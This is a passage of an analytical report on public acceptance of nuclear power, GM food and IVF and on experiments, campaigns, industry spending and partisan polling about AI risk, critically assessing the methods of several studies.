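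Fear of nuclear power lasted much longer in Japan. The Asahi newspaper's polls regularly found more people against restarting the country's reactors than in favour until February 2023, when 51% were in favour and 42% against. That change took nearly twelve years and a steep rise in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Britain, Ipsos polls for the nuclear industry's trade body found that support for new reactors fell by roughly ten points in the months after Fukushima but had recovered by December 2011. Distance from the accident presumably explains part of the difference, but Germany, as far from Fukushima as Britain is, shut eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest.

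Policy and public opinion then diverged. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought the decision was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Italy held referendums on nuclear power after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2011, about 94% of those who voted rejected new plants, though opponents of a referendum there often stay home, hoping turnout will be too low for it to count. A brief panic can therefore have lasting effects if a vote is held or a law is passed during it.

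Everyday use seems to have played little part in changing American opinion of nuclear power. Nuclear plants have supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity for decades, through both the low points and the recoveries in public support, and people can't tell from using electricity how it was generated. The recent recovery owes more to energy prices and climate change, neither of which is new evidence about how reactors perform. A long run without an accident may also have helped by letting memories fade.

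### Genetically modified food

Farmers began growing genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996, mostly maize and soya that resisted insects or weedkiller. No accident comparable to Chernobyl followed, and scientific bodies repeatedly judged the approved foods to be as safe as conventional ones. Yet in the European Union's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 23% of respondents agreed that GM food should be encouraged and 61% disagreed.

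A common explanation is that shoppers had nothing to gain from genetically modified food. A crop that resists weedkiller saves the farmer money but makes no visible difference to a loaf of bread, so the person eating it has no reason to accept even a tiny suspected risk. Europeans were much more favourable to genetic engineering in medicine, where diabetics have used insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s. Europeans also have no general objection to technology interfering with biology. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology* found favourable views of IVF among more than 6,000 people in six European countries.

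The rival explanation is that Europeans didn't trust the people who told them GM food was safe. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably passed to humans. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, and environmental groups campaigned hard against them.

A purée made from GM tomatoes comes close to a test of the two explanations. Two British supermarket chains sold it from February 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than ordinary purée, so shoppers could see the benefit and choose for themselves, and it sold well. Then in August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Other scientists disputed his work, but sales of the purée collapsed and the shops withdrew it in 1999. It was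 still as cheap as it had been in 1996, so a lack of benefit can't be what changed shoppers' minds. The episode supports both explanations. A visible benefit was enough to get people to buy GM food, but once they were worried, a saving of a few pence was much easier to give up than insulin would have been.

Mistrust after BSE can't be the whole explanation either. More than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, years before Austria found its first case of the disease.

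Europeans probably also lacked the "long use" that was supposed to reassure them. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients around 1999, the EU approved no new GM crops for several years, and food containing more than traces of GM ingredients must be labeled. Most GM crops that reach Europe feed animals, whose meat and milk carry no GM label. Americans have eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s without being reassured. For most of that time the ingredients weren't labeled, and people who don't know they are eating GM food can't be reassured by staying healthy. According to Pew, the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

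### What brought acceptance

The cases suggest that people are more likely to accept a technology they know works when they can picture who benefits, when users can see the benefit and choose whether to use the technology, and when there has been no dramatic accident.

| | IVF | Nuclear power | GM food in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary people can picture | Infertile couples | No | Mostly farmers and seed companies |
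| Benefit the user can see | A child | No, the electricity is the same | Rarely |
| Personal control | Yes | Very little | Some, through labels |
| Dramatic accident | No | Yes | No |
| Majority support | Soon after the first birth | Lost and regained in the US | No |

Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, since four conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in sixteen ways. The first two conditions go together in every case, as they usually would, because when users can see a benefit, other people can picture someone who benefits. IVF also met all four conditions, so its success could be due to any one of them, or to something missing from the table. For instance, few people's lives changed because a stranger used IVF, whereas a reactor or a new crop affects people who never chose it. The cases also differed in organised opposition and in trust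 in the authorities.

These cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. Most Europeans rejected GM food even though it had no disaster, so a clean record isn't enough. More than two-thirds of Americans approved of nuclear power in 1977, although they had no control over it and couldn't see what it did for them, so control and visible benefits aren't strictly necessary for acceptance. They may keep support steady when something goes wrong. That would fit nuclear power and the tomato purée, but IVF never had a disaster of its own that would test the idea.

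The evidence on accidents is the strongest, because it comes from following one technology over time instead of comparing three different ones. Support for the technology fell after accidents and usually recovered, sooner in some countries than in others. Fear of driverless cars similarly rose after the death in Tempe and later fell.

The three cases give little support to the idea that people come to accept a technology simply by living with it. Most Americans favoured IVF within days of the first birth, Americans have eaten GM food for decades without warming to it, and support for nuclear power has shifted with accidents and energy prices. Acceptance has also depended on the use. Most of the women who wanted IVF for married couples didn't want it for single women, and Europeans who accepted modified bacteria in a medicine objected to modified maize in their food.

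## Experiments with arguments, warnings and information

British shoppers stopped buying GM tomato purée after a scientist made a claim on television about GM potatoes. The purée hadn't changed, and few shoppers could have checked the claim. Most people also learn about the dangers and benefits of AI from what others tell them. Researchers can test the effects of such claims in randomised experiments more easily than the effects of accidents or years of use.

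### Headlines about catastrophe

After the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, critics complained that such warnings distracted people from harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, quotes a Nature editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite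 real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms.

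The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four should look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical significance. When they repeated the question in the third experiment with 4,800 new people, they estimated a rise of 0.11 points. Their p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

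Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms. A catastrophe that threatened humanity would presumably matter more than biased software, so some people may not have answered the question as intended. The ratings of capability and likelihood don't have this problem, and they show no sign of distraction either.

The experiments tested what individuals worry about, and a person can easily worry about two things at once, but a government department with ten staff has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence that one worry does not distract individuals from another, but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted in this way.

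### Articles for and against AI

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how single-sentence arguments affected Americans' support for developing AI. Support was 58% among those who read no argument, 59% among those who read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity".

Longer texts had bigger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave American adults from an online panel a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, covering jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the critical one lowered them by 0.80 points. The critical article also moved people 0.67 points towards thinking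 the risks outweigh the benefits, while the favourable one moved them 0.24 points the other way. The researchers report the same two figures, 0.67 and 0.24, for support for developing AI, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the reading groups with 829 and 877. If the groups were meant to be equal in size, the rule removed more than a third of each reading group, and those people may have had different views of AI. The comparison between the two reading groups is more reliable, since the same rule applied to both. They ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's expected effects, which is a lot for one short article.

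Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses a great deal of energy, or to read nothing. Each text came in two versions, one from a scientist and one from a news outlet. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives each effect as a percentage of its scale's full range so that the two experiments can be compared.

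| Effect compared with the control group (% of scale) | Favourable text | Critical text |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effects of AI on daily life and society (mock articles, 2024) | +7 | −13 |
| Expected effect of AI on the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | +10 | −15 |
| Importance of government regulation (mock articles, 2024) | no clear change | +4 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies (Brodeur and colleagues) | −2, could be chance | +3 |

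The critical text had the larger effect in both experiments, and beliefs about AI changed several times as much as views on regulation. Regulation was already popular in the control groups, so critical texts had less room to increase support for it.

Views on a policy moved further when the text was about that policy. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, and the favourable text raised support by 15 points on the 200-point scale. That text described how AI makes buildings more efficient, so it was close to a direct argument for the subsidy.

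The critical text also affected opinions beyond its subject. People who had read about AI's electricity use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, though electricity use is a fairly small part of that question. They seem to have carried a general impression of AI from one question to the next, like the British ChatGPT users, who worried less about humanity after getting help with an email.

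It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the environmental message. Their effects differed detectably on only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. But the news version also reported scientists' findings, so the experiment compared two respectable sources presenting the same science. It can't show how people would respond to the same message from a party leader, or from a chief executive with a product to sell.

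The form of the message may matter as well. In two experiments in Germany, 862 people read an article about AI and 868 talked to a chatbot about it. In the first, a text about progress raised trust in AI more than a text about risk. In the second, discussing progress rather than risk raised trust only indirectly, by making people less afraid. The researchers called the effects modest.

### Warnings about jobs

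Learning that automation threatens jobs can change people's beliefs without changing the policies they support. Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether reading about the threat makes people want the government to do more for workers. People who read about it revised their view of how much automation endangers American jobs. But the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) quotes Zhang's conclusion that they did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for it. They also didn't shift the blame from immigration and trade to machines, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

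Votes seem just as hard to move. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022) describes experiments in which Americans learned how exposed their own job was to technology, then chose between hypothetical candidates with different priorities. This information didn't change which priorities they favoured. It did make Republicans, whether their exposure was high or low, and independents with low exposure slightly more favourable to Republican candidates. Fear for their own jobs can't fully explain the shift, since it also occurred among people with low exposure.

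Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average effect of zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on the probable effects of automation on the labour market. Worry fell overall, because the findings were less alarming than many people had assumed. Demand for government policy rose in some groups and fell in others, depending on what people had believed beforehand.

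In an experiment with about 4,300 American workers, however, information about the threat of automation did have some considerable effects. In another experiment, people who said that robots or foreign competition had already displaced them supported nationalist policies more than others did, but this difference disappeared among those who learned the real cause of such job losses. An explanation may affect people with a personal grievance more than people who are only reading about the future.

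In the experiment closest to this topic, run in March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces part of their article's summary. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the date 36 years away had a slightly larger effect than the date two years away. According to both of these accounts, the effects were small and support for measures such as retraining barely changed.

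The forecasts also barely changed when people expected jobs to disappear. This null result therefore differs from Zhang's earlier one, where people accepted the information but still didn't want new policies. Here most people apparently didn't accept the forecast, and the experiment can't show what they would want if they did. A warning that transformative AI is two years away may be too far from people's expectations to be believable. That would explain why the later date did at least as well in one account, though an earlier experiment by other researchers found that people saw more risk in AI when its effects were near.

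All of these experiments rely mainly on survey answers. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding measure, recording signatures on Change.org petitions as well as opinions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Signing takes only a few seconds, so people who won't do it are unlikely to change their vote. The researchers wanted to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, and found that people knew little about it, expected it to be bad for jobs and wanted a good deal of government action.

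### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether to say so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Their reasons are that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

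The history of nuclear weapons fits poorly with the first reason, the avoidance of death. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in changing opinion, although it was full of death. They explain this by arguing that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War had made such destruction familiar. That may be right, but then familiarity is the important condition, and the avoidance of death explains little.

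Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On each of 15 screens, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last.

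The scores measure preference between messages. The test didn't measure anyone's opinion before and after, and it had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that any message persuaded anyone. One of the 18 messages would have come first even if none had any effect. A small difference in effect could also produce a large difference in score. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10%. If everyone could tell that the jobs message was slightly stronger, the extinction message would come last, even though it would have brought in nearly as many signatures.

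People may also choose messages they already agree with. Most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs well before October 2025, so a sentence about jobs would have sounded reasonable to them, while one about extinction would have sounded strange. A campaign that wants to change beliefs gains little by repeating what its audience already thinks. Agreement is a sensible place to start if the campaign wants people to act on a belief they already hold, which was Trippenbach and colleagues' aim. But their focus groups give some reason to doubt that agreement leads to action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

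The ranking is probably reliable for the messages tested. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, and existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. Among 18-to-24-year-olds it came fourth, which fits the polls in which young adults worried most about extinction. But each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower the average. Mental health would have scored around zero, in the middle of the range, without one line about an AI therapist that did very poorly.

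These results are compatible with the ones on headlines. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe makes it seem more plausible, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that people think other subjects are better reasons to act. Similarly, many voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among their priorities. An experiment to decide between the two campaign strategies would show each person one message, include a group that saw none, and count signatures or donations.

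The strategy also depends on everyday concerns producing laws that would help with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would apply to dangerous systems generally. But they accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The campaign would then have produced a law about the everyday concern but done little to reduce catastrophic risks.

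FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on a larger body of testing, with 8,255 Americans in short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments between December 2022 and August 2024. The institute advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This advice applies more to fatalism than to warnings of extinction, since most campaigners who warn of extinction also say governments could prevent it.

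### Tests before and after a warning

Several advocates have tested warnings without a comparison group, and their results are the most striking.

In early 2023, Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* described tests of news articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50 each. The material included a Vox article and a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading or watching one item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed likely causes of extinction, and on average 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time.

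A video about AI ending humanity could hardly fail the second measure, because people asked right afterwards what might end humanity will naturally think of AI. The researchers also counted any rise in a participant's estimate as raised awareness and a fall as no change. People who are guessing often give a slightly different number the second time. If 40% of participants had changed their guess at random, half of them, or 20% of the total, would have counted as more aware.

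The 6.8-point rise in the average is better evidence, because random changes would mostly cancel out. But it could still be a demand effect, since participants answered the same question twice in one sitting, with a warning in between, and could easily have guessed the purpose. If a third of them had raised their answer by 20 points to please the researcher, the average would have risen by 6.7 points without anyone being persuaded.

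In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had a control group, headlines about catastrophe raised the capability rating by a similar amount, 6% to 7% of the length of the scale. The questions were different, so the close match may be a coincidence, but an effect of roughly that size from a short warning is believable.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 79% of 100 Americans became more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes. Wilson randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read, then asked whether it had affected their concern. The study had no comparison group without a text and did not measure concern beforehand. The possible answers were "less concerned", "no change", and three degrees of "more concerned", so someone answering at random would have had a 60% chance of choosing some degree of "more concerned".

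The question also makes it easy to give a polite answer, because respondents are judging the effect of a text the researcher has just given them. Of the 100 respondents, 20 were Wilson's friends and family. Some of them had been hearing about AI risk from him for months, and he admits that some may have been too polite to tell him to stop. The other 80 came from Prolific and had no such tie.

Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the headline figure. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and an explanation of why AI systems take goals literally scored lowest, but the differences could be due to chance. The effect size of 0.228, which Wilson cites as a moderate impact on concern, measures how much the results differed between the four texts, not how much any of them changed people's minds.

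The third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

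Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 gave a higher range afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The mean rose by about six points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the middle ranges were 20 points wide, so it could only stay the same or move by 20 points.

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. Its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023. 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Self-selection can't make people's answers rise during an evening, but a rise among people who chose to attend reveals little about those who stayed away. If half of the people who attend such talks are persuadable but only a tenth of everyone else is, a campaign planned around this audience's results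 would persuade far fewer people than intended.

The missing answers could also change the result. About 180 people came to the talk, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If 23 of those 40 had lowered their estimates and the other 17 hadn't changed theirs, as many people would have lowered their estimates as raised them. There is no particular reason to think this happened, though people who are unimpressed by a talk are probably more likely to leave early.

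Kestin and Soares most emphasize the differences by prior knowledge. Among people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is plausible, since an argument is more likely to move someone who hasn't heard it before. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have been more likely than the others to feel that they had known little beforehand, which could explain some of the pattern. Asking before the event would have avoided this problem.

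### Weeks later, and after the other side replies

Most of these researchers measured opinion within minutes of the message, which is too soon to show that an argument changes public opinion, though it can show that the argument moves people. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect lasted. At that rate, its 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points.

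The best evidence that effects persist comes from the experiment with the algorithmic boss, where comments on the benefits of AI still had a small effect four to seven days later. A demand effect is also less likely there because the employer appeared to have changed. But a week is much shorter than an election campaign. Longer follow-ups are feasible, since researchers have measured the immediate and longer-term effects of news-style messages about solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

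The other gap is that these experiments don't show how people respond to competing arguments. Outside a survey, someone who reads that AI may kill everyone will probably also hear that the idea is science fiction, or that AI will cure cancer. In May 2024, the favourable mock article had half the effect of the critical one. If the effects added up, reading both would make a person more pessimistic, but by half as much as reading only the critical article. People may instead remember the last argument, or the more frightening one, or keep whichever suits the view they started with.

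Bingaman and colleagues included competing messages in their experiment, but the single sentences they tested shifted support by only one to three points, which left little for a reply to cancel. The Harvard event was closer to a real exchange. Kestin raised objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing, and estimates still rose. But Kestin was the moderator, and Soares could answer each objection. The result might have been different if a committed opponent had been given equal time, or had spoken a week later, when the audience had forgotten much of what Soares said.

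## Campaigns, public figures and political parties

Experiments show that a short text can change what people say about AI a few minutes later. But a real campaign has to reach people first, and they can ignore it, forget it or hear the other side. Since 2023 campaigners have warned about advanced AI in open letters, a bestselling book, films, online videos and protests, while companies and their political groups have paid to promote it. Hardly any of these efforts had polls taken just before and just after them.

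### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed it. The polls that found majorities for a pause all came afterwards, so they can't show whether the letter created that support or only gave people a way to express caution they already felt.

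In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral version of the pause question. The organisation told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. A pause was supported by 51% and opposed by 25%.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour and 41% against. In April, with very similar wording, Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% against. Differences between the polls, rather than the letter, could explain this 15-point rise in support. Between the same two polls, the share expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 9% to 48%. A public warning can't have caused that rise in optimism, so it must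 have come from differences between the polls. For instance, Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities offered more answer options.

The statement on extinction followed on 30 May and produced no lasting rise in concern in YouGov's polls. YouGov (2023) found in November that 18% were very concerned, the same share as in April.

Neither document seems to have found that the public was very worried about AI. Rethink Priorities estimated in April that 72% of adults worried about it only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years.

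### A book, a statement, films and protests

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. A month earlier, YouGov (2025) had asked Americans for the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war and 34% climate change. Repeating that question in October would have been an easy way to test the book's effect, but there doesn't appear to be a published before-and-after poll. The Harvard survey of Soares's audience measured the effect of an evening's discussion on people who had chosen to attend.

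On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. Even if all of them had been American adults, they would have made up about one in 2,700 adults in the United States.

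Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the institute, reports interviews with 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October, more than two weeks before the statement. 64% wanted no development of AI that far exceeds the best human performance at almost every mental task, at least until developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, including 30% who wanted it never developed. The poll is a useful baseline because few surveys cover something so close to transformative AI. Without a later poll to compare it with, though, it can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

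YouGov asked about AI's effects on society before and after the book and the statement came out. The negative share was the same in March 2026 as in June 2025, so general pessimism evidently didn't surge that autumn. Fear of extinction is harder to track because the question's wording changed. In June 2025, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race, and in March 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would. Since AI is a technology, the second figure should be higher unless worry about AI had fallen. But people don't answer that consistently, as YouGov's 2023 figures on nuclear weapons showed.

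Films and online videos can reach far more people than a book. 80,000 Hours released a YouTube video in July 2025 about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control, and it got millions of views. View counts include foreigners, repeat views and people who gave up early. They also don't show what viewers believed beforehand, and YouTube recommends such videos to people who already watch similar ones. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about hopes and fears about AI, opened in American cinemas in late March 2026. Quinnipiac had finished its March interviews by then and didn't ask about daily life again until September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and many other events, so its polls can't isolate the film's effect.

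Protests against advanced AI have been small. In September 2025 a handful of people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which attracted some press coverage but no polling. Protests against data centres draw more people. In May 2026 demonstrators gathered at Utah's state capitol to oppose a data centre planned for the state (WYSU, 2026). Opposition to local data centres rose in the Annenberg panel that spring and summer, but protests may have been as much a result of that rise as a cause.

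The letter from AI company employees came out in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents, so its effect on public opinion is hard to separate from theirs. None of the polls from that summer separates people who had heard of the letter from people who hadn't, so both its public reach and its effect on opinion are unknown.

### What a national poll could detect

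The lack of any visible effect is less damning than it looks. Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of adults and moves them by an average of 5 points, about as much as a good short message achieves in an experiment, and that half of the effect lasts. The national figure then changes by

0.10 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points.

The smallest change that two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can detect is about 4.4 points. Distinguishing a 0.25-point change from sampling error would take about 307,000 people per poll. Even if the same campaign reached every adult in the country, the lasting change would be 2.5 points, still well below what two ordinary polls can detect.

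A shift of 0.25 points still amounts to about 670,000 American adults. Twenty such campaigns would move the national figure by 5 points if their effects added up. A tracker would detect that change, but not how much each campaign had contributed. The national trend, whether flat or rising, is therefore weak evidence of whether any one campaign worked.

Campaigners could learn more by choosing at random who receives their message. They could show an advertisement in half of a set of similar towns, then survey both halves some weeks later. If individuals were chosen at random, a 5-point difference would just exceed the margin of error with about 800 people in each group. Choosing whole towns at random would require a larger sample, because neighbours resemble each other. The survey would also have to look unconnected with the campaign, as in the experiment with the algorithmic boss.

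### Industry advertising and the midterm elections

The industry's advocates have much more money than the people who wrote the letters, but there is no better evidence on whether they persuade anyone. Tech Brew (2026) describes sentimental commercials suggesting that data centres will save small towns. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the industry, had about $50 million that August for a campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

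According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, Build American AI has also gathered a list of at least 500,000 supporters, most of them through recruitment advertisements that cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and had 10 to 12 million views. That is about a dollar per name. The list is weak evidence of public opinion, because some of the advertisements asked people to help America "beat China", and one said that "Congress must act now", which a supporter of strict regulation could also agree with.

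The AI industry's own polls find more favourable views of AI than other polls do. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports an industry poll from May in which 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reports a July poll, commissioned by Build American AI, in which 56% had a favourable view. The difference isn't a four-point gain for the campaign, because different firms asked different questions. The July figure concerns the "beneficial aspects" that AI can provide, and that wording encourages favourable answers.

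Independent polls, such as the Quinnipiac one that Birnbaum reports, showed growing pessimism while the advertising money was being spent. The advertising didn't prevent that rise, but it may have made it smaller.

Election spending is an even poorer test of persuasion about AI, because most of the advertisements weren't about AI. The money went mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, supports light regulation. Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, favors stricter rules. Both networks largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, according to ArcaMax, and The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same in Texas.

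The results can support almost any story:

- NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This count presumably covers a different set of races.
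- In the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side.

The last figure is mostly about cryptocurrency. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and that he won. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

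Their biggest battle was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary there in June. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

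Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, read the election results as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. Bores told them that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign", though he is hardly neutral. The exit polls are less clear about why people voted as they did. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most opponents of local data centres voted for Democrats. Many of them would have done so anyway, and most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted Republican.

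### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

Politicians may have shifted public opinion on AI, while campaigners had no detectable effect. Most people don't study AI policy, so they may adopt the position of a leader they trust or reject that of one they dislike. Responses to YouGov's extinction question look like a clear example of such elite cues, because concern rose sharply among liberals after 2023 and stayed level among conservatives.

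The positions that political leaders took in September fit this account. The Blaze reports that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. But the two sides had started to shift long before September.

| Measure (groups compared) | Date | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left minus right |
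|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Democrats, Republicans) | 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| AI will end humanity, concerned (liberals, conservatives) | 2023 | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| More concerned than excited (Democrats, Republicans) | June 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| A technology will end humanity, concerned (Democrats, Republicans) | March 2026 | 46 | 37 | +9 |
| More concerned than excited (Democrats, Republicans) | June 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 |
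| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (2024 vote) | September 2026 | 72 | 61 | +11 |
| AI will end humanity, concerned (liberals, conservatives) | September 2026 | 61 | 44 | +17 |
| Risks of AI very serious (Democrats, Republicans) | September 2026 | 53 | 29 | +24 |

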